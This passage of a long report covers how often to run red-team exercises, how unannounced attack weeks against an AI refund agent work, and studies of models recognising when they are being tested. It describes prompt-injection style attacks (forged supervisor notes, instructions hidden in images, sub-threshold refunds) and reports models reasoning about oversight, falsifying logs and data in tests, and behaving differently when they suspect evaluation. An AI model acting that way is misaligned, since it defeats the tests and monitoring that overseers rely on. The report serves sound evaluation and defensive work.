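Many flaws arrive with a new version of the product rather than at random times. If experts test the version just before release and then every quarter, the average wait after release falls to *T*(1/*p* − 1), which is 91 days in this example, and half of the flaws never reach customers. A retailer that releases one version a quarter could get this improvement without extra tests by moving its sprint to just before the release.

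### Where the formula fails

The formula treats each test as a new chance to find the flaw, but software with a fixed set of attacks repeats the same ones. Suppose the agent has 100 flaws, and the weekly software can reach 70 of them, with a 10% chance of finding each one per run. After a year it will probably have found all 70, but it will never find the other 30, even if it runs every hour, because *p* is zero for them. Experts with a 50% chance of finding each flaw per test would be slower on the 70, but in four quarterly tests they would find about 28 of the 30.

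A long run of clean results may therefore mean that the agent has improved or that the software has found everything it can. The retailer can tell the two apart by checking which of the experts' findings the software missed. Experts have blind spots too. If none of them reads French, repeating the sprint won't reveal a false claim that works only in French, which is another reason to rotate the team.

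Repetition helps with flaws the software can find, because a language model's answers vary. If an attack works one time in fifty and the software sends it five times a week, the chance of success in any week is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. Sending it 50 times a week raises that chance to 64% and cuts the average wait for a success from 69 days to less than eight. Sending it 50 times every ten weeks uses the same number of attempts as five times a week and gives an average wait of 75 days. For these flaws, the total number of attempts matters far more than how often the software runs.

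A company can only estimate *p* for flaws that nobody has found, and it can do this by comparing the findings of independent groups of testers. If bounty hunters report 40 weaknesses and the red team had already found 30 of them, the red team's chance of finding such a weakness was about 75%. This estimate is too high if both groups try the same obvious attacks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a goal that would require a similar comparison. The company wants its internal red team to become better at finding potential jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. It already plans to assess the threat of jailbreaks continually, using red-teaming, bug bounties and intelligence on likely attackers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the goals in the company's safety roadmap are not hard commitments. Still, a goal based on what the red team finds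 is harder to meet with superficial exercises than a promise to hold four exercises a year.

### Three years for banks

The ECB treats three years as the normal interval between TIBER-EU tests, which are secret, months-long attacks on live systems. Its reason is that the tests need too many people and cost too much for firms to run them very often. The interval is therefore not based on how quickly new weaknesses appear.

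Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, a significant bank's voluntary test does not affect the timing of its next mandatory DORA test. An AI developer could adopt the same rule, so that a week of automated attacks or a brief test of a new permission doesn't postpone the next full sprint.

A three-year interval would be too long for an AI developer. A company that ran a red-team exercise when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would not have been due for another until November 2025, three months after OpenAI released GPT-5.

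### The EU code's triggers

The EU's Code of Practice uses both dates and triggers to determine when companies evaluate their models. Samwald and colleagues distinguish light evaluations, which may be automated, from a full assessment of a model's systemic risks. A company chooses its own trigger points for light evaluations and must justify them. They can be based on elapsed time, the computing power used in training, the stage of development, wider user access or the tools available to the model.

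A full assessment must take place before the model goes on the market. The company needs another if it has reasonable grounds to believe that events have materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The code gives several examples:

- The model's abilities or behaviour have changed materially, perhaps because of further training or new tools.
- People use the model differently, or it has become part of different products.
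- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New evidence suggests that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, or testing methods have greatly improved.

If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The February permission to redirect parcels illustrates the same principle on a small scale, although the code covers only the most capable general-purpose models.

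As a backstop, the code normally requires a developer to update the safety report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months. The developer can skip an update if the model's abilities, behaviour and tools have not changed, if a more capable model will follow within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed. It must also review its whole safety framework at least once a year.

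Samwald and colleagues ask only that red-teaming of network and physical security be "frequent" and appropriate to the risk, but they require companies to check at least every six months who has access to unreleased models. Leaving the red-teaming interval open makes sense when companies and attacks differ so much, but it also lets a company call almost any schedule frequent.

### Intervals in company policies

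METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of twelve AI companies as they stood in December 2025. Nine say something about when the company evaluates its models:

| Company | When it evaluates a model |
|---|---|
| Naver, a South Korean internet company | Every quarter, as a goal, and sooner if performance has increased sixfold |
| Microsoft | During and after initial training, before deployment, and at least every six months |
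| OpenAI | Before an outside release of a frontier model, and when new features or large gains in ability make earlier assessments out of date |
| Google DeepMind | At a frontier model's first outside release, and again for versions with meaningful new abilities or materially better performance |
| Amazon | During training, before deployment, and before major updates to released models |

There are good reasons to retest a model that nobody has changed. Microsoft checks every six months for progress from later training and new tools, even if the underlying model is the same. An earlier Anthropic policy also required a new evaluation after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways to draw out a model's abilities. Anthropic chose a fixed interval because it had no better way to measure those improvements. OpenAI regards a single evaluation as a lower bound on what people may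 later get a model to do.

Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. GovAI reports that under the new policy, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR also quotes, requires large AI developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must do so every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule.

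Most of these intervals apply to reports or to evaluations of what a model can do, and none of the timing rules that METR quotes sets a schedule for red-team exercises. Such evaluations may include red-teaming, but they often measure how dangerous a model would be without safeguards, whereas a sprint tests whether the safeguards and the people watching them can stop an attack.

A developer may have good reason to keep such a calendar private. Anthropic removes some details from its public safety roadmap, partly to avoid revealing too much to attackers about its current protections. Attackers could use a public calendar to learn when the red team was busy elsewhere. The quarterly plan for the retailer is therefore a design rather than a copy of a developer's published practice. A security vendor that recommends quarterly tests may also be selling them, and its advice is an opinion unless it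 can show that quarterly tests work better than tests at another interval.

### The pace of 2026

The rules behind a red-team test can go out of date within a quarter. Anthropic issued four versions of its scaling policy between September 2023 and the end of 2025, then brought five into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, and a red team that began a quarterly cycle that day would have finished it under version 3.3, which took effect 91 days later, on 26 May. These dates track policy changes rather than model releases.

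SecureBio had only four business days to test OpenAI's Astra, and more frequent exercises would not have helped. It needed earlier access, which a company can provide by starting the test when a near-final version is ready rather than after announcing a launch date.

Incidents can also happen between scheduled sprints. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and a developer whose quarterly sprint had begun on 1 July would not have started another until October. Under the code's triggers, a serious incident with a similar model could prompt a new assessment even at a company that wasn't involved in the break-in.

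These examples support having new models, new permissions and serious incidents trigger exercises, rather than relying on fixed dates. Scheduled sprints are still useful, because a developer that releases every few weeks may never find time for a deeper attack unless it reserves the time in advance.

### Shallow tests, repair backlogs and tired staff

A company that wants more frequent tests but won't hire more people has to make each test shorter. Suppose the retailer's experts test every six and a half weeks instead of every thirteen, for half as long each time. If every hour of searching is equally likely to reveal the flaw, each test's chance of finding it falls from 50% to about 29%. The average wait to find the flaw falls only from 137 days to 133. If the experts also lose time relearning the system, and their chance falls to 25%, the wait rises to 159 days. A test that lasts five working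 days will also miss any attack that takes eight to build.

With a fixed staff, the objection that frequent testing is shallow is largely correct. Extra testing helps when it adds something new, such as software that repeats known attacks while the experts keep their full two weeks. Short triggered tests can also work well because their target is small. Two people may need only a few days to test the agent's permission to change delivery addresses, but much longer to test the whole agent.

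Finding flaws faster helps little if the builders can't repair them. Suppose each quarterly sprint produces 30 findings and the builders can fix 20 per quarter. After a year, 40 remain open, and a criminal who stole the list would have 40 ways to attack the retailer. In the earlier calculation, weekly software tests found a flaw 70 days sooner on average than quarterly expert tests. If the software's reports delayed repairs by more than 70 days, customers would be exposed for longer than with the quarterly tests alone.

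But the flaws exist whether or not anybody has found them, and a fuller list lets the builders fix the most dangerous ones first. One repair may also resolve several findings. If 12 of the 30 are different wordings of the same false claim of authority, the rule that refunds go only to the original card may deal with all 12. When severe findings from the last sprint are still open, the red team should spend the next one testing repairs instead of looking for more faults. It should still test new permissions before launch, or more flaws would reach customers.

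Frequent exercises can also exhaust people. Red teamers may spend weeks reading harmful material, builders have to interrupt other work, and analysts may investigate alerts that turn out to be drills. An analyst who has closed fifty such alerts may close the next one without looking, even if it is a real theft. Automating the attacks can reduce the red team's work, but somebody still has to check the results, so a badly tuned tool can shift that work to the builders.

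The retailer can run most automated attacks against a copy of the agent, where they won't set off the analysts' alerts, and ask people to examine only new kinds of failure. It can also rotate red teamers between attacking and preparing tests. If repairs still take the builders longer each quarter, or the analysts keep spending less time on each alert, the retailer should test less often or hire more people.

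## What does an unannounced attack week measure that a scheduled exercise cannot?

A red team can test whether an attack works and whether anyone at the company notices it and responds in time. Advance warning mainly affects detection and response, because it makes analysts more attentive but doesn't change the filter or the payment software. If the builders might adjust a filter before the test date, the retailer can test a frozen version of the agent on emails the builders haven't seen.

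An unannounced attack week measures what share of attacks the analysts catch when they aren't expecting one. They probably catch more in a scheduled exercise than on an ordinary night shift, because they know an attack is coming. The retailer can't calculate this share from real fraud, because it never learns about the fraud that everyone missed. In an unannounced exercise it can, because the red team has a list of every attack.

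### What to count

Four measures describe how well the people watching an AI service performed:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Attacks that the blue team recognised, divided by all attacks made | Counting an alert that an analyst dismissed |
| Time to detection | From the attacker's first harmful action until somebody recognises the attack | Leaving out the attacks that nobody recognised |
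| Time to containment | From the same starting point until the attacker can do no more damage | Stopping the clock when analysts freeze one account and the attacker still has another |
| Correct escalation | The share of recognised attacks that reached the right person, with the facts needed for a decision, within the company's time limit | Giving credit for alerting everybody |

In the kettle case, an alert appeared 38 minutes after the refund, but the analyst closed it as a false alarm, so the attack counts as missed. If the filter had blocked the email without telling anyone, the retailer would have lost no money, but it wouldn't have known about the attempted fraud. The retailer should list such cases separately.

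Analysts could score perfectly on all four measures by freezing every account that asks for a refund. The retailer therefore also needs to count how many honest customers the analysts blocked that week.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) describes how to collect the evidence for such figures. After the attack, the blue team adds its own actions to the red team's timeline, supported by records such as incident tickets. It identifies the control that caught each step it detected and can note where staff departed from their usual procedures. It also searches its logs for the steps it missed, because a system may have recorded them without being connected to the monitoring. The blue team can reject a red-team finding if it gives reasons. The ECB doesn't convert this evidence into a grade, and a TIBER-EU test has no pass mark.

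### How TIBER-EU keeps a test secret

In a TIBER-EU test, the blue team doesn't know about the test and can include staff at outside suppliers. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends making the control team as small as possible. The control team has a leader with authority over the whole test and a few people who know the firm's systems and business. It usually also has a senior executive, so that the leader can get an urgent decision without telling anyone else. It may also include someone from a supplier that runs part of the target.

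All parties use a code name for the firm being tested. Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* reports that each significant bank facing a mandatory test must appoint a single point of contact to keep the test secret. If the firm improperly tells the blue team about the test, the authority may refuse to certify it.

Secrecy takes a lot of work. The ECB estimates that during the 14 or 15 weeks of planning and carrying out the attack, the leader will spend 10 to 30 hours a week on the test, and every other member 8 to 16. Its estimates for the leader total about 410 to 950 hours over the entire test. It acknowledges that members may find it hard to do their normal jobs without making colleagues suspicious, and suggests non-disclosure agreements partly to protect them.

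The attack lasts at least twelve weeks so that the testers have time to enter the firm's systems, move through them, reach their targets and get out. Real attackers may prepare for longer, and they can bribe or blackmail employees, which the testers' contracts should forbid. To compensate, the control team can give the testers help, called a leg-up, when they are stuck. The ECB expects the control team to prepare leg-ups in advance so that creating a login, for example, doesn't set off an alarm. It also requires a record of the help and advises against leg-ups that disable a security control or give the testers direct access to the target.

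The test can stay secret even after the defenders detect the red team. The control team can use a cover story, such as saying that the suspicious activity was a local penetration test. It can also order the red team to pause until the defenders relax, then continue by another method. It normally lets the defenders escalate an alarm through management, because escalation is part of the test. The control team therefore needs trusted people near the top of the chain who will hear the alarm and can intervene before the response harms the business or involves the police.

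An AI developer could use the same arrangement on a smaller scale. If the retailer rents its model, someone at the supplier must also know about the exercise in advance, because the supplier may detect the attacks through its own monitoring and suspend the retailer's account.

### An attack week at the retailer

In this invented example, the retailer's control team is the head of risk, the operations director, a payments engineer and a contact at the company that supplies the model. Two months before the attack, the red team opens ten customer accounts and buys a few things with each, because brand-new accounts would look suspicious. All the money and parcels will go to the retailer itself.

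When the week begins, the control team records who is on shift and which version of the agent is running. The red team then makes ten attacks, all of which get past the filter.

| Time | Attack | Number | Analysts recognised it after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, midday | A complaint with a false note from a supervisor | 2 | 12 minutes and 40 minutes |
| Tuesday, afternoon | Instructions hidden in a photograph of a broken product | 2 | 180 minutes; never |
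| Wednesday, all day | A series of refunds too small to set off the alert | 2 | Never; never |
| Thursday, evening | A request to redirect a parcel to a new address | 2 | 25 minutes and 55 minutes |
| Saturday, 3 a.m. | Another complaint with a false supervisor's note | 2 | 200 minutes and 310 minutes |

The analysts recognised seven of the ten attacks, taking 117 minutes on average. That average leaves out the three attacks they missed, so the median for all ten, 190 minutes, is a better summary. Five of the ten, including the three missed, went unrecognised for at least 200 minutes.

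A scheduled exercise would probably miss the contrast between Monday and Saturday, because it would take place in office hours with experienced analysts at their desks. On Saturday, the night shift took more than three hours to recognise a trick that the day shift had caught in under an hour. With only two attacks at each time, the difference could be chance, but the retailer can ask the night shift what happened.

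If the filter had blocked Monday's emails, the control team could have given the red team the exact layout of the company's internal notes. The attack would still have tested the analysts, but it would not have shown that an outsider without that information could get that far, so the report would have had to mention the help.

A week is long enough to test defences against frauds that pay out in minutes, but not against an intruder who spends two months working towards the customer database. An AI developer worried about theft of its unreleased model needs an exercise closer to the ECB's twelve weeks.

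### Choosing the week

Suppose the control team picks one week at random from the thirteen in each quarter, and the analysts know this. At first, each week has a 1-in-13 chance. After *k* quiet weeks, the chance that the attack comes in the next one is 1/(13 − *k*), so the surprise gradually disappears:

| Quiet weeks so far | Chance of an attack next week |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8% |
| 6 | 14% |
| 10 | 33% |
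| 12 | 100% |

If the exercise takes place early, say in week 3, the analysts also know that they will not be tested again for the next ten weeks.

The control team can avoid both problems by making a fresh draw each week. Every Monday, it could shuffle the thirteen spades from a pack of cards, draw one, and have the red team attack that week if it is the ace. The chance of an attack is then 1 in 13 every week, whether the last one was a week ago or months ago.

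But some quarters will have no exercise, because the chance of going thirteen weeks without one is (12/13)¹³, or about 35%. Another 26% of quarters will have two or more exercises, which could fall in consecutive weeks. Over a year, the draws average four exercises, and the chance of having none is less than 2%. Raising the weekly chance to 1 in 6 would reduce empty quarters to about 9%, but the retailer would have to run more than two exercises a quarter on average.

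No method can guarantee an exercise by a certain date and still surprise analysts who are counting down to it. But if the retailer draws a card each week to decide whether to attack, and always attacks after 25 weeks without an attack, only about one exercise in seven will be predictable. Exercises will also be no more than half a year apart, which may satisfy a board that objects to leaving the schedule to chance.

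The analysts can also look for clues outside the draw, such as the red team's schedule. In the quarterly plan, the four red teamers are busy with the sprint in weeks 1 to 4 and week 8. If the retailer never holds an attack week while they are busy, the analysts can relax for five weeks out of thirteen. To prevent this, the retailer could hire outside attackers for some exercises, or keep two red teamers out of every sprint so that the analysts can't treat their absence as a sign of an attack.

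### What seven out of ten can show

The analysts detected 70% of the attacks, but ten attacks are too few to measure their detection rate well. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%, so the retailer's analysts might normally miss most attacks of this kind or very few.

Improvement is even harder to show. If the analysts catch five attacks out of ten in one exercise and eight out of ten in the next, a manager who credits the new training may be wrong. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear about a quarter of the time even if nothing had changed.

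If the true rate stayed the same, four exercises with ten attacks each would narrow the interval to about 53% to 83%, assuming 28 of the 40 attacks were detected. To estimate a rate near 70% to within ten percentage points, the retailer would need about 80 attacks, or eight attack weeks. By then it would probably have changed the agent, the alerts and some of the analysts.

These calculations also assume that catching one attack does not change the chance of catching another. In practice, an analyst who catches one forged supervisor's note will search for others, so the second is easier to find. The red team can reduce this problem by varying its methods and accounts.

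Even a few attacks can reveal a serious failure. If the analysts had missed all ten, the upper end of the interval would have been about 31%, and the retailer would know that its monitoring was poor. A single miss can also show what to fix. Wednesday's small refunds went unnoticed because each was below the alert's threshold, and the retailer can correct that without knowing its detection rate. An attack week is therefore better for finding out why attacks are missed than for tracking the detection rate from quarter to quarter.

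### Hospital inspections

There is better evidence on the effects of surprise in hospitals than in companies, because researchers have studied large numbers of hospital inspections. Many countries accredit hospitals by sending inspectors to check them against written standards, usually on dates set 6 to 12 months ahead. Critics say the advance notice lets hospitals "put on a show".

Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, tested the criticism in Denmark with a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigned whole hospitals rather than individual patients. They invited all 30 public hospitals, and 23 took part. Every hospital received a date for a meeting with the inspectors and had reason to expect the inspection in the two days before it. The inspectors visited eleven hospitals at the expected time and the other twelve about three months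 early.

Teams of one doctor and one nurse checked 113 indicators of organisation, care and patient safety in each department they visited, producing 16,202 usable measurements. The hospitals fell short on 4.0% of these in the surprise inspections and 3.5% in the announced ones. The estimated difference of 0.6 percentage points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval: 1.3 points fewer failures in the surprise group to 2.5 points more). Ehlers and colleagues had expected surprise to double the failure rate from 5% to 10%. The result excludes an increase that large, but not one of 2.5 points, which would still be large relative to the 3.5% failure rate in the announced inspections.

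Ehlers and colleagues discuss an important weakness of the trial. Its results stayed private and did not affect accreditation, so the hospitals that expected inspectors had no formal reason to prepare. If they did nothing, both groups were unprepared, and the trial could not show what preparation would have achieved. An earlier Australian pilot, which Ehlers and colleagues describe as the only previous empirical study of the question, had suggested that more organisations would fail if inspectors came at short notice.

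The lack of consequences makes the trial a poor guide to a high-stakes audit of an AI company, but perhaps a fair guide to an internal exercise, whose results also stay private. The bigger difference is that the inspectors checked whether hospitals met standing requirements, and didn't stage an emergency to see who noticed. An AI developer can therefore learn more from the trial about its written procedures, which may look much the same with or without notice, than about how attentive its analysts are.

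An American study is more informative about attention. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, inspects them without warning. In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared patients admitted during an inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before or after it. Their data covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012 and came from Medicare, a public health insurance programme mainly for older people.

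Of the 244,787 patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, against 7.21% of the 1,462,339 admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.22. If the inspections caused this gap, they prevented about 290 deaths. In major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was 0.38 points. Barnett and colleagues randomly shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, and the real fall in mortality was larger than 99.5% of the changes they found with shuffled dates.

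The fall in deaths did not seem to come from what inspectors concentrate on, such as infections caught in hospital. In *Under Scrutiny*, Harvard Medical School's account of the study, Miller reports the researchers' suggestion that doctors and nurses were more vigilant under observation. Patients fared better during inspections even though, as Jena told Medical Xpress in *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017), an inspection is "an enormous fire drill" whose distraction could have harmed them.

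These inspections were unannounced, but staff knew about them once the inspectors arrived. The study therefore compares weeks when staff knew they were being watched with weeks when they didn't, much as an AI company might compare a scheduled exercise with ordinary work. The results support the idea that people pay more attention when they know they are being watched, and that the improvement goes away afterwards. The effect on mortality was small, and the researchers inferred from the pattern that vigilance explained it, but didn't measure vigilance. The results also can't be used to predict how much a warning would raise an analyst's detection rate, because recognising fraud is very different from treating patients.

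An exercise can measure normal attention only if its attackers stay hidden. Strangers with visitor badges in the monitoring room would reveal the exercise on the first morning.

### Guards who saw the test beforehand

On 26 June 2003, guards at the Y-12 National Security Complex, a US nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, defended it against four simulated attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would lose two decisively. They won all four, and the plant's federal manager became suspicious and ordered an inquiry.

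The US Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General reported in *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) that two of the defenders had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before. The order of the attacks was secret, but certain events at the start of each simulation showed which attack was under way. Both men denied that this had influenced them. The inspectors concluded that the results were "tainted" and that nobody should rely on them.

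The inspectors interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s. Managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, and whether there would be a diversion. Guards had parked trucks to use as cover. Managers had replaced weaker guards with better ones and kept others armed and waiting, which could add six or seven defenders to a normal shift. Some guards had disabled the laser equipment that registered simulated hits, either by removing its batteries or by smearing its sensors with mud or Vaseline.

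The DOE Office of Inspector General found this testimony compelling but had no documents to support it. Witnesses accused two employees of passing on secrets, which both denied. The two said that training concentrated on the plant's most vulnerable places, which the tests also targeted, so a guard might mistake good preparation for a leak. The simulations may also have been too pessimistic, but because the guards had seen the plans, nobody could tell whether they would have won without them.

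The plant had another leak nine years later. After a security breach in July 2012, inspectors prepared new tests of the guards (DOE Office of Inspector General, *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials*, 2012). The government emailed a test to the plant's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the guards' company. The test then reached shift captains and their subordinates, who used it as a "training aid" (*DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*). The document's heading included the words "Test Key", but the security employees told the inspectors they hadn't noticed it. The email didn't include an instruction to keep the test secret.

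Both cases show how a test's contents can reach the people being tested, and an AI company has the same weak points. In 2003, the guards' company helped plan the tests that its own staff then took, and it received a fee that depended partly on its performance. An AI developer would repeat this mistake if it put the head of monitoring on the control team and tied that person's bonus to the detection rate. Neither case measures the value of surprise, because nobody ran the same tests with uninformed guards. In 2003 the guards also knew that an exercise was taking place.

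In late 2000 or 2001, the guards' company learned that stand-by guards had taken part in earlier tests. It then began recording where everyone was at a given moment and starting the exercise from those positions, so that managers couldn't bring in extra people. The record of shifts at the start of the retailer's attack week serves the same purpose.

### What surprise costs

Unannounced exercises can damage trust. An analyst who spends Saturday night chasing a fraudster and learns on Monday that it was a colleague may feel tricked. If the control team used a cover story, a colleague has also lied to her. The retailer can limit the damage by telling new staff that such exercises happen, and by reporting faults in systems and procedures without naming individuals. It should also keep the results out of performance reviews. This would make analysts less resentful and give them less reason to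 look for leaks.

The Danish trial is mildly reassuring about stress. Ehlers and colleagues report that managers and staff at the hospitals visited by surprise gave inspectors positive feedback, and that the surprise visits seemed no more inconvenient than the announced ones. But people may be polite to inspectors, and nothing depended on the results. An analyst who thinks she has let a criminal steal from customers is under more strain. The control team can tell her it was an exercise soon after it ends, and give the night shift time to recover.

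An exercise also takes up working time. If an analyst spends two hours investigating each of the ten attacks, she loses 20 hours that she could have spent on real fraud. The defenders may overreact as well. The ECB notes that drastic containment might be right in a real attack but is out of place in a test, where the attackers will never deliberately do harm. Still, if analysts would shut down the whole service over one refund, it is useful for the company to find out, and better to do so while a control team can stop them.

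The greatest danger is that defenders may dismiss a real attack as a drill. This risk depends on how common drills are relative to real attacks. Four attack weeks a year produce 40 exercise attacks. If the retailer also has 400 real attacks of similar seriousness a year, about one in eleven serious alarms is a drill, and analysts have little reason to doubt an alarm. If it has only ten real attacks, four out of five serious alarms are drills, and a tired analyst will be tempted to ignore alarms.

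The ECB warns that defenders who suspect a test may abandon their normal procedures, which makes the exercise less realistic and teaches the firm less. The best safeguard is a strict rule that analysts treat every alarm as real until the control team tells them otherwise. They should have no number to call to check whether an alarm is a drill, because they would call it every time. The control team should reveal the exercise if the response is about to do harm, or if a real attack arrives during the exercise and the defenders need to know which activity belongs to the red team.

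This rule is a greater burden on a small company. A retailer with one analyst on each shift can't have her responding to a false emergency when there may also be a real one. It may prefer to run the test attack only when a second analyst, who knows about the exercise, is available to handle real alarms.

### Combining both kinds of exercise

TIBER-EU is for firms whose technology and security are already fairly mature, and an AI company should likewise run scheduled exercises before unannounced ones. If the retailer has no alert for unusual refunds, its analysts can't catch the kettle email however attentive they are. The red team would spend a week on a surprise attack to discover something the builders could have told it in a short meeting.

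Once the basic alerts exist, the retailer can use each kind of exercise to interpret the other. Suppose the analysts practise with a new refund alert in the joint review after a sprint. Some weeks later, the red team attacks without warning, using different wording and another account. If the analysts recognised the practice attacks but miss this one, the alert may be too narrow, or the analysts may be too busy or too used to false alarms. The retailer can check the logs to see whether the alert fired. If the analysts struggled even when they expected the attack, more surprise exercises won't help until they have better tools or training.

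The retailer can also replace some attack weeks with single attacks spread over the year. One attack a week at a random hour gives 52 attacks, and each is closer to an independent test because analysts have usually stopped looking for the last one. If they recognise 36 of the 52, or 69%, the confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%. Single attacks are also less disruptive, but they can't test how the company copes with several emergencies at once, or whether a serious alarm reaches the right executive during a busy weekend. The retailer might therefore still hold one or two full attack weeks a year.

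A company that doubts whether surprise matters can measure its effect. Before each attack, the control team would randomly decide whether to warn the analysts, then later compare detection rates with and without a warning. If a warning raised detection from 50% to 70%, the company would need about 93 attacks of each kind to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. At one attack a week, the retailer would need more than three and a half years. An AI developer with several monitoring teams could finish in a few months, provided the teams don't warn each other.

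## What if the AI system can tell that it is being tested?

An exercise can be secret from every employee and still look like a test to the model. The retailer's control team can hide an attack week from the analysts with a random draw and ordinary-looking customer accounts. But the refund agent reads every email and sees the result of every order lookup, so an implausible complaint or an empty order history may reveal the exercise. If the agent is more careful than it would be with real customers, the test result will be too favourable. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness".

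A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or write that it suspects a test and then act as it would have anyway. Suspicion distorts the result only if it changes the model's behaviour, but most published figures cover recognition and written suspicion because these are easier to measure. A model that suspects a test may behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it concludes that nothing in the scenario is real.

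### How well models recognise tests

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell that they are being tested, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They asked nine leading models to judge which of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from tests and which came from real use. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues report in *EvalDetectBench* (2026) that the scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

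Li and colleagues, who work at LASR Labs and the UK institute AISI, then tested twelve models, including newer ones, on 746 transcripts. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the transcripts and questions were different. The choice of real conversations also matters, since all the models rated those written by one Claude model as more like real use than the other real conversations.

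In both studies, the researchers asked the models directly whether a transcript came from a test. A model carrying out a task may never consider that question. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper bound on how well a model would recognize a test unprompted, assuming the model answers honestly when asked.

### Suspicion that a model doesn't write down

Evaluators also look for unprompted remarks about testing in a model's answers and chain of thought. These remarks give a lower bound on how often the model detects a test, because it may detect one without writing about it.

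Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six models whose internal activity researchers can inspect. In each, they found a signal that separated test questions from ordinary conversation with an AUROC above 0.7. They then had each model answer each of 1,000 questions from an honesty test three times. At least 93.9% of every model's outputs contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the internal signal hardly predicted which outputs would contain one. The signal might partly reflect the different style of test questions rather than suspicion. But when the researchers pushed the internal activity of some models towards the "test" side, those models mentioned testing more often, so the signal is at least connected to what they write.

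In June 2026, Anthropic described the rates of evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model as "significant, and not always verbalized". It also reported that Sonnet 5 wrote about being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

### From 2% to 20.6%

OpenAI and Apollo Research first reported in September 2025 that such remarks had become more common while OpenAI was training its o3 model. They measured the increase during a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, which look for misaligned behaviour, the share of answers in which the model wrote that someone might be testing its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no such tests. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

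The model didn't behave better as a result. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI and Apollo report that misbehaviour stayed about as common or increased in many of the alignment tests. In one test, the model could falsify a log. Between the end of this training stage and o3's release, falsification fell from 95.2% of runs to 0.7%, and reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

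Experiments that suppress a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence on whether that awareness changes its behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites tests for covert misbehaviour in which removing a model's remarks about being tested could make such behaviour more common. Anthropic weakened the internal signals of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports modest increases in some misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, and limited effects on its other tests. Anthropic suggests that the model may detect misuse by checking whether it is being tested, in which case it would run the same check on requests from real criminals.

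Other results suggest the effect is small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests when their beliefs about their situation changed. It also cites a finding that written suspicion has little effect on behaviour. Awareness therefore seems to change what some models do in some tests, and nobody has established a correction that works for all of them.

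### Three assessments of GPT-6 Astra

The figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) vary widely by type of test. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks, and Apollo tested the model in six invented scenarios designed to elicit deception or sabotage.

| Setting | Model | Runs in which the reasoning showed awareness of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Original coding work | Several models | 0.76% |
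| Replayed coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replayed coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's scenarios, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

In the replayed tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, which is 53% less often for Astra. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness of being tested, the difference was about 57%. The suspicion that the models stated therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, although they could still have had suspicions they didn't state that do explain it.

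Apollo was more cautious. It had only three days for testing, and Astra's reasoning showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for Sol.

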